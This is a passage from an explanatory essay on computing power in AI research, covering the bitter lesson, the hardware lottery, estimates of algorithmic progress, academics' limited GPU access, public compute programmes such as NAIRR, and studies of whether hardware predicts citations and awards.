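The first step is the weakest. Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, gives a factor of about 32 in a decade. Ho and colleagues estimate that training compute grew about a million-fold between 2014 and 2023. Cheaper computation can't explain most of that growth, so developers must have bought more chips and run them for longer. Course material from the University of Edinburgh makes the same objection. *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023) goes further, arguing that "brutal scaling" made some sense only while Moore's law held, and that the law had stopped working a decade earlier. Prices can also rise, as they did for one-year H100 contracts between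 October 2025 and March 2026. Sutton's "massively more computation" did become available to organisations that could pay for it. For a university group on a flat budget, the first step was false, and building in human knowledge may have been the right choice.

Within days, the roboticist Rodney Brooks disputed the third step in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that the winning systems contain plenty of human design too. For example, people built into image-recognition networks the fact that an object stays the same object when it moves across the picture. This is a fair objection to drawing the division too sharply, but a network with that one fact built in still relies far more on data and compute than the programs it replaced.

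Even if every step of Sutton's argument holds, his conclusion is about which methods to work on. It doesn't justify running an existing method with ten times the compute when a better split of the budget would work as well.

### Which ideas the chips favour

Whether a method uses computation well depends on what machines exist. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) coined the title phrase for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

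Her main example is neural networks. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by 1989, but ordinary processors were badly suited to multiplying large tables of numbers and ran short of memory bandwidth when training networks with many layers. Several groups built special chips in the 1980s and 1990s, but these failed for lack of customers. Researchers did not turn to GPUs, which were developed for graphics and games, until the 2000s. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

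Chip makers then began designing for the kinds of models that had already succeeded. By Hooker's figures, a new chip took two to three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop, so firms wanted to be sure that the models they designed for would last. This put ideas outside the mainstream at a disadvantage. For example, capsule networks, an image-recognition design meant to cope better with rotated objects, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs and TPUs.

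Hooker concedes that nobody can rerun history with different chips, but a partial test is possible for the transformer. It suits GPUs because they can process all the tokens of a training passage in parallel, whereas its predecessor, the LSTM, takes tokens one after another. If this were the only reason for the transformer's lead, the lead should disappear when researchers count FLOP instead of hours. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) made this comparison on small models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. So the transformer also did better per FLOP, and its lead grew with scale. The hardware may still have helped indirectly. Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on how to scale LSTMs, while researchers have spent years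 finding good settings for transformers.

### How fast the same result gets cheaper

The success of larger models is surprising because better methods have quickly reduced the compute needed for a fixed level of performance, though researchers disagree about how quickly.

Ho and colleagues analyzed 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 that researchers had evaluated on the same few collections of text. They took the Chinchilla formula and assumed that each year multiplies the "effective" parameters and data by a fixed factor, so that a 2022 model performs as if it were larger and had been trained on more text than an identical model from 2018. They fitted this factor to the models' results and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Over nine years, that rate would reduce the compute needed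 about 22,000-fold, though no pair of models in their data shows a reduction even half as large. They estimate that 60 to 95% of the improvement in performance came from more compute and data, and the rest from better algorithms.

A fit of this kind can't easily separate the effect of better algorithms from the effect of more compute. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that labs decide how much compute to use after seeing how good their algorithms are. If labs with better algorithms use less compute, the fit overstates progress, and if they use more, it understates it. Experiments that hold the algorithm fixed show a much larger benefit from extra data than the fit by Ho and colleagues (an exponent of about 0.37 against 0.04). As a first pass, Whitfill takes this to mean that the true rate of progress is about nine times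 slower, which would lengthen the halving time from eight months to about six years. Whitfill warns that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons, so this result is better read as a measure of how fragile the eight-month estimate is.

Gundlach and colleagues avoided the problem by removing well-known improvements from small models one at a time and measuring how much extra compute was needed to make up the loss. Together, the improvements, including the move from LSTM to transformer, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate savings. Even with generous allowances for better data and other changes they didn't test, the total stays below 100. Their estimate reaches 3,360 only when they extrapolate to the compute budgets of 2023, several orders of magnitude beyond their runs. Nearly all of that figure comes from the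 transformer and the Chinchilla balance, whose savings grow with the size of the run.

If that is right, efficiency and scale are much less separate than advocates of Green AI suppose. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at around 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of better algorithms may have reduced the compute needed by only a factor of 20, less than the hardware gains of the same period. Developers at the leading edge reduced it by a factor of thousands or more. Small labs may also be unable to discover such improvements, because the improvements look modest or even harmful until someone tries them at scale.

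Other estimates use different measures. The Dwarkesh Podcast study paired the published model designs of 2019 to 2025 with the public text collections of the same years and trained every combination with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better model designs by a factor of only 3.7. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places 179 models on one capability scale built from 38 benchmarks and compares capability with training compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) reviews the published estimates and adds a best guess that includes post-training (everything developers do to a model after pretraining).

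| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Podcast | Easy benchmarks, very small runs, 2019–2025 | 1.6-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Loss, extrapolated to 2023 budgets | 2.1-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Combined benchmarks | 6-fold (range 1 to 50) |
| Epoch AI | Best guess, with post-training | 10-fold (2 to 50) |

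The higher estimates come from benchmarks, and developers increasingly choose training data to suit the tasks these benchmarks test, so the estimates may be too high. It still seems safe to assume a saving of at least 1.6-fold a year, and a several-fold saving is likely at the scale of the largest models.

### Why developers spend the savings

A developer whose methods improve sixfold in a year can train last year's model with a sixth of the compute, or train a better one with the same amount. On the 2025 scale of Ho and colleagues, where GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, the best available model improved by about 0.55 units a year. Using the same compute with better methods gains about 0.3 units a year, while training last year's model with less compute gains nothing. The ten best models of late 2025 were within about 0.2 units of one another, or some four months of progress, so a lab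 that used better methods only to reduce compute would soon have fallen out of that group. A lab that held its compute constant would also have fallen behind, but more slowly.

The same pull exists on a smaller scale in academic work, where Birhane and colleagues found that authors mostly praised efficiency for letting them scale up. OpenAI's models show how much a developer gains by using greater efficiency to improve performance. According to Epoch AI, gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 and did substantially better on MMLU.

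### The case against scale, and the record since 2024

In *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI*, Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker (2025) dispute the assumptions that greater scale drives better performance and that every interesting problem needs a large model. They also object that compute demands grow faster than performance, which raises costs and environmental damage. In their view, the focus on scale leads researchers to neglect problems in areas such as health and education where large models are not the answer, and lets a few companies decide what AI research is for.

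In a 2025 essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, Hooker argues that the link between training compute and performance has become highly uncertain. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM. Dubach notes in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* that Hooker found the same trend across two years of submissions to a public leaderboard for open-weight models.

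These comparisons show less than they seem to. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. By the 6ND rule, the model with 22 times fewer parameters used only about five times less compute. A fivefold saving between models released seven months apart is large, but in line with the faster estimates of algorithmic progress. The comparisons also match new small models against older large ones, so they don't show whether a small model can beat a large one from its own generation. When Ho and colleagues compared models within the same family, built with the same methods and data, capability rose with training compute in all three families they examined.

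Hooker's claim fits the record of the leading models better. In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a very large model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how many people found it disappointing. GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 on the scale of Ho and colleagues, well above GPT-4o at 1.77, but OpenAI's o1, released two months earlier, scores 2.28 at its highest setting. Developers use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models such as o1 to write out a long series of intermediate steps before answering. Every model that advanced the frontier on that scale after October 2024 was a reasoning model. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that switching to reasoning models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have.

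Progress seems to have sped up as well. Ho and colleagues estimate that the yearly gain rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units in April 2024, although their method also raised many false alarms when they tested it on synthetic data. Epoch AI reports that capabilities rose over the past year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the most likely reason. This seems to conflict with the idea that more training compute is the only reliable way to get a better model, and it supports Varoquaux and colleagues' argument about the first assumption. Better data is also expensive. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, and that Surge AI, a data supplier, has had revenue above $1 billion.

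Their second assumption needs a different kind of evidence, since a frontier score can't settle whether a hospital needs a frontier model.

Willison (2024), summarising an essay by Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Benedikt Ströbl, described a shift in the prevailing story from scaling up models to scaling up inference, the compute used to run a trained model. On hard competition mathematics, a reasoning model's accuracy rises by roughly equal steps each time the number of tokens it writes is multiplied by the same factor.

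By the rule of 2 FLOP per parameter per token, a 70-billion-parameter model uses 70 trillion FLOP to answer a question in 500 tokens. If it first writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning, it uses 41 times as much, and the developer or the customer pays for that compute on every question. A benchmark score now depends partly on how many tokens the developer was willing to pay for during the test, so two teams with the same model can report different scores.

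## Who has the hardware, and what the others do

Larger training runs, better data and long chains of reasoning all cost money, and most researchers can use only a few GPUs. The fullest survey of language researchers on the subject dates from July 2021, when a working group of the ACL emailed 19 questions to the society's members and posted them on Twitter. Lee, Puerto and colleagues (2023) analysed the 312 replies in *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research*. Students sent 38.5% of the replies, academic postdocs and professors 34.3%, and industry researchers 24.7%.

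### How many GPUs people can use

Of the 312 respondents, 229 estimated how many GPUs they had available. Professors and managers gave the average per researcher in their group. Sixty-two percent of the 229 had fewer than eight. The estimates add up to about 11,200 GPUs, and 87.8% of these respondents accounted for only 9.7% of the total. The headcounts and averages below are approximate because they are calculated from the published percentages.

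| Respondents | People | GPUs between them | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those with the fewest GPUs | 201 | 1,090 | 5 |
| Those in between | 13 | 530 | 40 |
| Those with more than 100 GPUs | 15 | 9,590 | 640 |

These totals measure access rather than ownership, so two colleagues who share a cluster of 200 GPUs might each report 200. The count also treats a gaming card as equal to a data-centre chip. The exact shares are therefore doubtful, but correcting for these problems would probably still leave the distribution far from equal.

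The sample is also skewed. Nobody from Africa replied, only 13.8% of replies came from Asia and Australia, and people frustrated by a lack of hardware were probably more likely to answer. Lee and colleagues call the disparities they found "more indicative than representative".

Three years later, academics still had only a handful of GPUs. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions in April 2024. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and the better-equipped could use four for weeks or 8 to 16 for days. Only 10% had access to H100s, then the newest generation. Universities mostly own their machines, and 85% of respondents had no budget for renting GPUs from cloud companies. Buying is cheaper for steady use. A machine with eight A100s, the generation before the H100, cost less than $200,000, while reserving the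 equivalent from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000.

At one extreme, a professor at an American liberal arts college had four gaming GPUs in a desktop computer. At the other, a Swiss respondent expected the country's universities to share what turned out to be 10,000 H100s.

Fifty people recruited through word of mouth, Twitter and Slack are weak evidence of what is typical, but published papers show a similar pattern. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) reports that accepted papers used a median of four GPUs and a mean of 46, so a few papers used very large clusters. According to *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026), papers at leading language conferences reported a median GPU capacity of 624 teraflops, about the peak speed of two A100s. These medians show how much hardware was enough for a published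 paper, which may be less than the researchers wanted.

There seems to be no newer survey of academics' hardware. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026), an overview published in November, still gives the 2024 figures of four GPUs and 85%.

### Industry and academia

Fifteen people reported having more than 100 GPUs. Researchers at large companies reported more GPUs than the other groups, but Lee and colleagues found no significant gap between industry and academia. They attributed most of the inequality to a few extreme outliers, and there were outliers in every group.

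Their statistics can't rule out a gap, however. They divided respondents into students, postdocs, professors, and researchers at small and at large companies. A first test, which uses only the ranking of the answers, indicated a difference somewhere among the five groups. They then compared the groups' averages in pairs. Because that meant ten comparisons, they required a p-value below 0.005, and the comparison between large companies and professors had a p-value of 0.083. Averages work poorly for such lopsided data. In a group of 50, a single respondent with 3,000 GPUs raises the average by 60 GPUs and makes it so uncertain that the test will miss all but the largest differences.

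Papers show a clearer gap. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) compared the hardware described in 2,333 papers from NeurIPS 2021. Teams with industry authors reported hardware five times as powerful as other teams did, and about 30% of industry teams had better equipment than the best-equipped academic teams. The 2026 study of language papers found a much smaller gap, with industry participation associated with 84.8% higher reported GPU capacity. That study compares papers from the same year, venue and topic, which removes the part of the gap caused by companies choosing topics that need more hardware. The fivefold figure includes that part, and a few very large clusters can also inflate it.

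The gap between companies and universities is widest among the largest models. Besiroglu and colleagues took 650 notable machine-learning models and picked out those in the top quarter by training compute for their time. Academic labs working alone built about 65% of these in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. Companies working alone built around 81% in 2022. Of the 23 models with over a billion parameters released that year, companies alone produced 16 and universities alone produced one.

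A university group could have increased its compute every year and still dropped out of the top quarter if other groups increased theirs faster, so academics weren't necessarily using less compute than before.

The newest counts put academia's share lower still. Allen and Taufer report that industry produced nearly 90% of notable models in 2024 and that Epoch AI, which keeps the list, identified none from academia. The United Nations University (UNU) puts industry's share for 2025 at over 90%. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which uses the same list, warns that Epoch AI's staff choose the models by hand and that the list isn't a census. A model qualifies by advancing the state of the art, attracting many citations or having historical importance. Those criteria favour expensive general-purpose models, so a modest university model for a rarely studied language would probably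 not qualify. The list is good evidence of who builds the leading models, but not of who does research.

Nur Ahmed and Muntasir Wahed argued in *The De-democratization of AI* (2020) that the divide also exists within academia. They analyzed 171,394 papers from 57 computer-science conferences and found that large firms and elite universities had increased their presence since 2012, when deep learning took off, while lower-ranked universities lost ground. The firms collaborated mostly with elite universities. Ahmed and Wahed attributed these changes to unequal access to compute, but this is an inference because they counted papers, not GPUs.

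Recent budgets in the United States fit that pattern. Allen and Taufer cite a survey of 57 computing departments that grant PhDs. Annual research spending rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million in one year at the 90th percentile, but hardly changed in the bottom quarter.

### How a lack of hardware shuts people out

Researchers who lack hardware give up pretraining first. Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed academics and found that only 17% ran pretraining experiments, all on models with fewer than a billion parameters. To find out what was possible, they also timed a few training steps on each of several machines and extrapolated to the full run. The table gives their results for three models from Pythia, a family of open models built for research.

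| | Four RTX 3090s (gaming GPUs) | Four A100s | Eight A100s | Eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of the machine in 2024 | about $13,000 | $85,000 | $160,000 | $250,000 |
| 1 billion parameters | 77 days | 18 days | 9 days | 4 days |
| 2.8 billion parameters | 485 days | 71 days | 35 days | 15 days |
| 6.9 billion parameters | 1,769 days | 170 days | 77 days | 32 days |

Khandelwal and colleagues present this as good news, and for the 1-billion-parameter model it is. Its developers used 64 GPUs for three days, or 192 GPU-days, while four A100s can train it in 18 days, or 72 GPU-days. But the largest model in the table was trained on only about 300 billion tokens, less than a sixth of the text in the run priced earlier. Each figure also covers only one run, so H, the number of experiments, is 1. A student who wanted to compare ten designs at a billion parameters would need four A100s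 for six months.

Expertise matters almost as much as chips. With default software settings, the 18-day run takes 41 days. Khandelwal and colleagues got it down to 18 by trying up to 22 combinations of memory-saving methods on each machine, and found that the median combination took more than twice as long as the best. Many universities also have practical obstacles. Forty-one percent of respondents couldn't spread a job over several machines, and one reported waiting up to two or three days for GPUs, and longer before conference deadlines.

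A lack of compute also makes it harder to check earlier results. In the 2021 survey, 34.3% of respondents said they often or always failed to reproduce an earlier result because they lacked compute, and another 41.4% said this happened sometimes. Students had significantly more trouble than researchers at large companies (p = 0.002), the only comparison between job sectors that passed the strict significance threshold. In the previous year, 57.4% of all respondents had been unable to run experiments important to one of their own projects. Researchers at small companies reported few GPUs but the least trouble running experiments, perhaps because they choose projects to fit their machines. Even with enough hardware, researchers couldn't reproduce several of the newest commercial models, because the companies keep the training details secret.

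Peer review can add to the pressure. Within three years, reviewers had asked 30.1% of respondents for experiments that were too expensive for them, and 77 people had received such a request more than once. About two thirds (65.9%) thought the criticism unjustified, although authors aren't neutral judges of their reviewers. About a third (34.3%) said more compute would often or always have made the community value their work more, while 31.4% said it rarely or never would have. Most (83.7%) wanted reviewers to justify requests for further experiments.

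It is harder to establish that large models now have fewer critics. Besiroglu and colleagues argue that academics will play a smaller part in evaluating and scrutinising these models because they no longer build them. Part of their evidence comes from about 1.2 million machine-learning publications in 25 subfields between 2012 and 2021. In language modelling, a 10% rise in the use of words such as "GPU" and "large-scale" in abstracts was associated with a 2.76% fall in the share of papers written only by academics, compared with 1.73% across all the subfields. Companies moving into a commercially promising subject would produce the same correlation even if no academics left, and the number of academic papers could grow while their share fell.

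OpenAI's CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, suggests what the field loses when outsiders can't run controlled pretraining experiments. CLIP performed much better than its predecessors, and researchers at first credited its training objective. According to Khandelwal and colleagues, it took three years for more controlled experiments to show that the objective had received too much credit. They argue that the field may have settled on one approach too soon in the meantime.

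Some critics also take jobs at the companies. Ahmed, Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (2023) that 21% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2004 and almost 70% in 2020. Besiroglu and colleagues say companies can offer them higher salaries, compute and proprietary data. Nobody has separated the effect of GPUs from that of pay. The move into industry may have reversed, at least for recent graduates. According to a summary of the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026*, the number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada rose by 22% between 2022 and 2024, and the additional graduates went into academia. Since university hardware remained scarce over those years, something other than GPUs must have drawn them to academia or kept them out of industry.

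### What smaller labs do instead

Most academics start from a model that someone else pretrained. Between 70% and 80% of the respondents to the 2024 survey used GPUs for work such as fine-tuning, inference and training small models, and 57% analysed existing models. Fine-tuning needs little hardware. Lee and colleagues cite a test that took about seven minutes to adapt a large version of RoBERTa to a language task on one gaming GPU.

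Research tends to follow the models that companies release. The number of NeurIPS papers that used or studied BERT and its close relatives rose from 20 in 2019 to 65 in 2021, when they made up about 3% of the conference's papers. In the 2021 survey, 75.6% of respondents said their work would benefit if developers released small versions of pretrained models alongside the large ones. Developers of open-weight models now commonly do so. For example, Meta released Llama-3 in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

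Outsiders can study how a model works if they have its parameters, but the largest open models don't fit on a laboratory's own GPUs. Northeastern University's National Deep Inference Fabric runs large models on a public cluster and gives American researchers shared access to the models' internal computations.

Researchers can also test commercial models without GPUs by querying them over the internet and paying per token, although large test suites have become expensive too. Security research suits a modest budget. *NAIRR at 2 years*, a progress report from the US National Science Foundation, describes a team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette that studied AI coding assistants. The team built a tool called MalInstructCoder to test whether an attacker could make the assistants insert malicious code while their output looked normal, and found a new security risk.

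All of this work depends on decisions that companies make. A paid interface hides the parameters, and the company can change or withdraw the model, after which nobody can repeat the experiment. Open weights remain available, but developers seldom publish the training data with them, so outsiders can't easily study how particular texts shaped the model. Besiroglu and colleagues add that releases can steer outside research towards topics that suit the developer. When Meta released its OPT models, for example, it suggested that open collaboration could help to reduce bias and toxicity. (Bias is worth studying whoever suggests it, so the influence isn't necessarily harmful.)

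Small-scale pretraining remains possible too, with the risk, noted by Gundlach and colleagues, of missing ideas that pay off only at scale.

### Public compute

Governments can pay for machines that no single laboratory could buy. The main American programme for AI is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation (NSF) launched as a two-year pilot in January 2024. It gives researchers time on existing public supercomputers, along with credits and services donated by companies.

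The pilot's initial capacity was smaller than it looked. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, estimated it at the equivalent of about 5,000 H100s, while Meta alone planned to have over 350,000 by the end of 2024. One ageing supercomputer, Summit, made up 87.5% of the pilot's capacity and was due to close in October 2024. The other systems together were equivalent to just over 600 H100s, and NAIRR projects could use only part of their computing time.

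The programme has since added newer machines. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*, a slide presentation by Dahan (2026), lists five university systems with a total of 1,360 H100s and similar chips, plus many older GPUs. Running continuously at the speed assumed earlier, the 1,360 chips could complete about 200 of the 7-billion-parameter runs in a year. NSF counted over 800 research projects between the pilot's launch and September 2026, and the public clusters also serve users outside NAIRR. The resource is therefore useful for fine-tuning, evaluation and small pretraining studies, but far too small to train a leading model.

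Getting time on it is fairly simple. Researchers at eligible US organisations can submit a proposal of up to three pages at any time. At least two reviewers assess each one, and a committee matches the successful proposals to machines and may grant less than they requested. Applicants hear within three months, and those who succeed must use their time within a year and make the results public. A newer start-up option gives up to three months on one system after a two-week review. Anthropic and OpenAI offered model access through the pilot as of January 2026, but Dahan listed the offers from Amazon, Google and Nvidia's cloud service as "on pause".

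Use of NSF's national computing resources is uneven, even among eligible researchers. Allen and Taufer report that between 2014 and 2023, researchers at the universities with the most research activity made up about 71% of users and used roughly three quarters of the computing time. Those universities also employ many of the people who need such machines, so the figures don't prove that the system is unfair. But applicants must estimate the compute they need, ideally from earlier tests, which is easier for a group that already has GPUs.

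In Canada's 2024–2025 competition for time on national systems, the Digital Research Alliance of Canada could award only 21% of the GPU time that researchers requested, compared with 76% of the storage.

Several European countries have built larger machines. JUPITER, at the Jülich research centre in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips of the H100 generation and opened in September 2025. It belongs to EuroHPC, the joint supercomputing programme of the European Union and other participating countries, which awards time through open calls. Britain's Isambard-AI, in Bristol, opened the same year with about 5,400 chips of the same generation. These machines also run other scientific work, such as climate simulations, so language researchers can use only part of their capacity.

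Switzerland is the clearest example of public hardware bringing pretraining back within reach of universities. In September 2025, its two federal institutes of technology and its national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open model with versions of 8 and 70 billion parameters, which they trained on the centre's supercomputer. Few countries have made so many GPUs available to so few universities, and the project also needed a large engineering team.

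Besiroglu and colleagues would reserve public compute for work that companies are likely to neglect, such as interpretability, safety, models for neglected diseases or under-resourced languages, and risky ideas that could open new directions. They don't want governments to fund copies of company models. On that view, an interpretability project that needs 50 GPUs is a better use of a public cluster than training a chatbot that is worse than existing ones. However, some questions, including how abilities change with scale, can only be answered by training large models.

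By the end of 2026, NSF was turning the pilot into a permanent service. In September it chose the San Diego Supercomputer Center to run a NAIRR Operations Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. UC San Diego Today's *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (2026) puts the award at $35 million over five years and lists the centre's tasks, which include building a single national portal, supporting users and coordinating the organisations that supply the computing. In August, NSF also announced a $100 million programme of state and regional AI infrastructure hubs. Its current award for ACCESS, which gives researchers in all fields time on NSF's supercomputers, is due to end in 2027. The $35 million buys no GPUs, because the grant's terms, listed in GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, limit it to operations, management and coordination.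 The capacity of the permanent resource will therefore depend on what federal agencies, universities and companies contribute.

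## Whether more hardware brings acceptance, citations and awards

The shortage of GPUs in universities would matter less if research done on modest hardware were accepted, cited and given awards as often as the rest. Two recent studies test this by comparing the GPUs named in papers with how those papers fared. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, by Yuexing Hao, Yue Huang and colleagues, covers work on foundation models, the large pretrained models that others adapt to many tasks. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, by Shuai Chen, Tong Bao and colleagues, covers language research of every kind. Both conclude that more GPUs don't guarantee influence, but they describe the link between hardware and citations quite differently.

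| | Hao and colleagues, October 2025 | Chen and colleagues, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5,889 accepted, plus rejected and withdrawn papers from ICLR | 13,921, all accepted |
| Subject | Foundation models | Any language topic |
| Conferences | Eight, in machine learning and language | ACL, EMNLP and NAACL |
| Years | 2022–2024 | 2020–2025 (citations only to 2023) |
| Papers that give a number of GPUs | About 17% | 38.5%, with the GPU model |
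| Extra source | Survey of 229 first authors | Conference award records |

### What authors disclose

Both studies miss any GPUs that a paper doesn't report. Chen and colleagues labelled 400 papers by hand, tested several language models against the labels, and ran one of the best over the full text of all 13,921. About half the papers (49.6%) named an identifiable GPU model, and 38.5% also gave the number of GPUs. The share that gave both rose from about 15% in 2020 to 49% in 2025. Papers seldom report how long the GPUs ran. In a check of 240 papers that named their GPUs, only 92 mentioned anything about use, such as running time or number of runs, and the details were too varied to convert into GPU-hours.

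Hao and colleagues found less. Their software extracted a number of GPUs from about one paper in six and a GPU type from about one in four. They then asked first authors about 312 papers. For 288 of these the authors could give a number of GPUs, but the software had found one in only 116, so 60% were missing. (The paper says that human readers found the number in 172 papers. But 172 is exactly 288 minus 116, and the counts for GPU type and GPU-hours follow the same pattern, so these are probably the papers where it was missing.)

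Even published GPU counts are rough. For 140 papers, Hao and colleagues compared the published count with the one the author gave them. The two matched in 54 cases. In 65 the author had used more GPUs than the paper stated, and in 21 fewer. Some authors said they had run experiments that did not appear in the final paper, or had used several clusters and named only the one that produced most of the results.

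Hao and colleagues give the size of their study as both 5,889 and 6,517 papers. The first figure counts only accepted papers. The second adds 751 papers that were rejected by ICLR or withdrawn, minus 123 of these that another conference in the study later accepted. The growth of foundation-model research from 2% of accepted papers in 2022 to 35% in 2024 is calculated from the 5,889. The counts by type of institution (4,851 academic, 1,425 industrial, 239 other) add up to 6,515, so they include the rejected and withdrawn papers, as do the disclosure rates. The choice of total matters little for the hardware results, because only about 1,100 papers give the number of GPUs used.

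### Acceptance

The claim about acceptance has changed between versions of the work. On the study's web page, *Chasing Compute*, Hao, Huang and colleagues say that more computing goes with higher acceptance rates. The paper's abstract links computing to citations instead, although the introduction still ties GPU access to acceptance at all eight conferences. The data can't support a claim about all eight, because only ICLR published its rejected papers.

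At ICLR, rejected papers had on average fewer GPUs, less total computing speed and fewer authors than accepted ones. But Hao and colleagues say the two distributions look very similar, and they report no statistical test. The main text gives 613 rejected and withdrawn papers, while the appendix implies 628 after duplicates are removed. Nearly all of them come from 2024. The keyword search matched 11.88% of rejected papers that year, only 0.41% in 2023, and no ICLR papers at all from 2022.

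If rejected papers disclosed their GPU counts as rarely as the others, only about 100 of them gave a number. Accepted papers averaged 46 GPUs, with a standard deviation of 933. With that much spread, the average of 100 papers has a standard error of about 93 GPUs, twice the accepted papers' average. A gap between the averages for accepted and rejected papers is therefore almost no evidence of what reviewers reward.

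Removing the 123 resubmitted papers also excludes any paper that was published a year late because its team first had to find GPUs for the experiments that reviewers asked for.

The language conferences provide some indirect evidence. Papers that reviewers find sound but that miss the main programme can appear in a companion series called Findings, and Chen and colleagues applied their method to 9,917 of these. Findings papers that gave full details used a median of two GPUs, against four for the main conference, and their typical hardware was about a fifth less powerful. This is consistent with reviewers slightly favouring better-equipped work. But Chen and colleagues collected the data for another purpose and didn't adjust these medians for year or topic, so a different mix of subjects could also explain the gap.

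Hao and colleagues also cite an analysis of ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2022, in which review scores mainly followed how novel and clear reviewers found a paper. This is evidence against reviewers having a large direct preference for hardware, though a big experiment may help a paper look novel.

None of this evidence covers papers that were never written. More than half of the researchers in the 2021 ACL survey had recently been unable to run an important experiment, and conferences have no record of studies abandoned at that stage. Data on rejected papers could improve, because CVPR required a hardware form with every 2026 submission, including those it rejected.

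### Citations

Chen and colleagues needed one number for each paper's hardware. They took each GPU setup that a paper described, multiplied the number of GPUs by the peak speed of one, and kept the largest result:

$$C_i = \max_{g}\,(n_{i,g} \times p_g)$$

Here $n_{i,g}$ is the number of GPUs of type g in paper i, and $p_g$ is the peak speed of one GPU of that type in the low-precision arithmetic used for training. If a team tests its code on one H100 (just under 1,000 teraflops) and runs its main experiment on eight A100s (312 teraflops each), the paper's capability is 8 × 312 = 2,496 teraflops, and the H100 adds nothing. Capability measures the equipment the team had rather than the computing the result took, so it would be the same whether the eight A100s ran for an hour (8 GPU-hours) or for 30 days (5,760 GPU-hours).

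By this measure, hardware is very unevenly spread. From 2020 to 2023, the top 20% of papers each year accounted for between 83.9% and 89.9% of reported capability. The same papers received 27% to 32% of the citations and 20% to 33% of the awards.

The contrast between the top group's share of hardware and its share of citations is less informative than it looks. Ranking papers by hardware puts most of the hardware in the top group by construction, and nobody expected citations to rise in proportion to GPUs. A more useful comparison is with 20%, the share of citations the group would get if hardware made no difference. The best-equipped papers received between 1.35 and 1.6 times that share.

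Chen and colleagues also counted how often well-equipped papers became highly cited, meaning in the top 10% for their year and conference. Out of 1,000 papers, 200 would be in the best-equipped fifth, and 29 of those (14.5%) would be highly cited, compared with about 73 (9.1%) of the other 800. Papers in the best-equipped fifth were therefore about 1.6 times as likely to be highly cited, but most of them were not, and most highly cited papers came from outside that fifth.

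Such counts don't adjust for differences in citations between topics and conferences. Chen and colleagues therefore ranked each paper against papers on the same topic from the same year, and estimated how that rank varied with capability, holding constant the conference, year, topic, team size and number of institutions. They limited the analysis to papers from 2020 to 2023, so that each had had time to gather citations, and used the 2,194 that gave both the type and the number of GPUs.

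| Outcome | Change for ten times the capability | Added R² |
|---|---|---|
| Citation rank within topic and year | +3.52 percentage points | 0.0042 |
| Citation rank within broader field (OpenAlex database) | +1.26 points, compatible with zero | 0.0009 |
| Citations, on a logarithmic scale | +18.8% | 0.0052 |
| Average number of citations | +61.2% | not defined |
| Chance of being in the top 10% cited | +3.84 points | 0.0043 |
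| Chance of an award | +0.86 points, compatible with zero | 0.0011 |

In a topic with 40 papers that year, 3.52 points is a rise of less than one and a half places. A tenfold increase in capability is also large, roughly the gap between the middle paper in the sample and one in the best-equipped 5%. At 2024 prices, it means going from about $85,000 of A100s to about $850,000, although a laboratory would spread that cost over many papers.

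R² is the share of the variation in an outcome that a statistical model accounts for. Adding hardware to the model raised it by 0.0042, or less than half of one percent. In a slightly smaller sample of 2,077 papers, the other factors together accounted for about 9%, and adding the authors' and institutions' earlier record raised that to 13%, an increase more than ten times as large as hardware's. However, nearly all the variation in citations is unpredictable from this kind of data, so a factor that adds little to R² can still matter to the people it affects. For example, most researchers would be interested in a rise from 10% to almost 14% in the chance of a highly cited paper.

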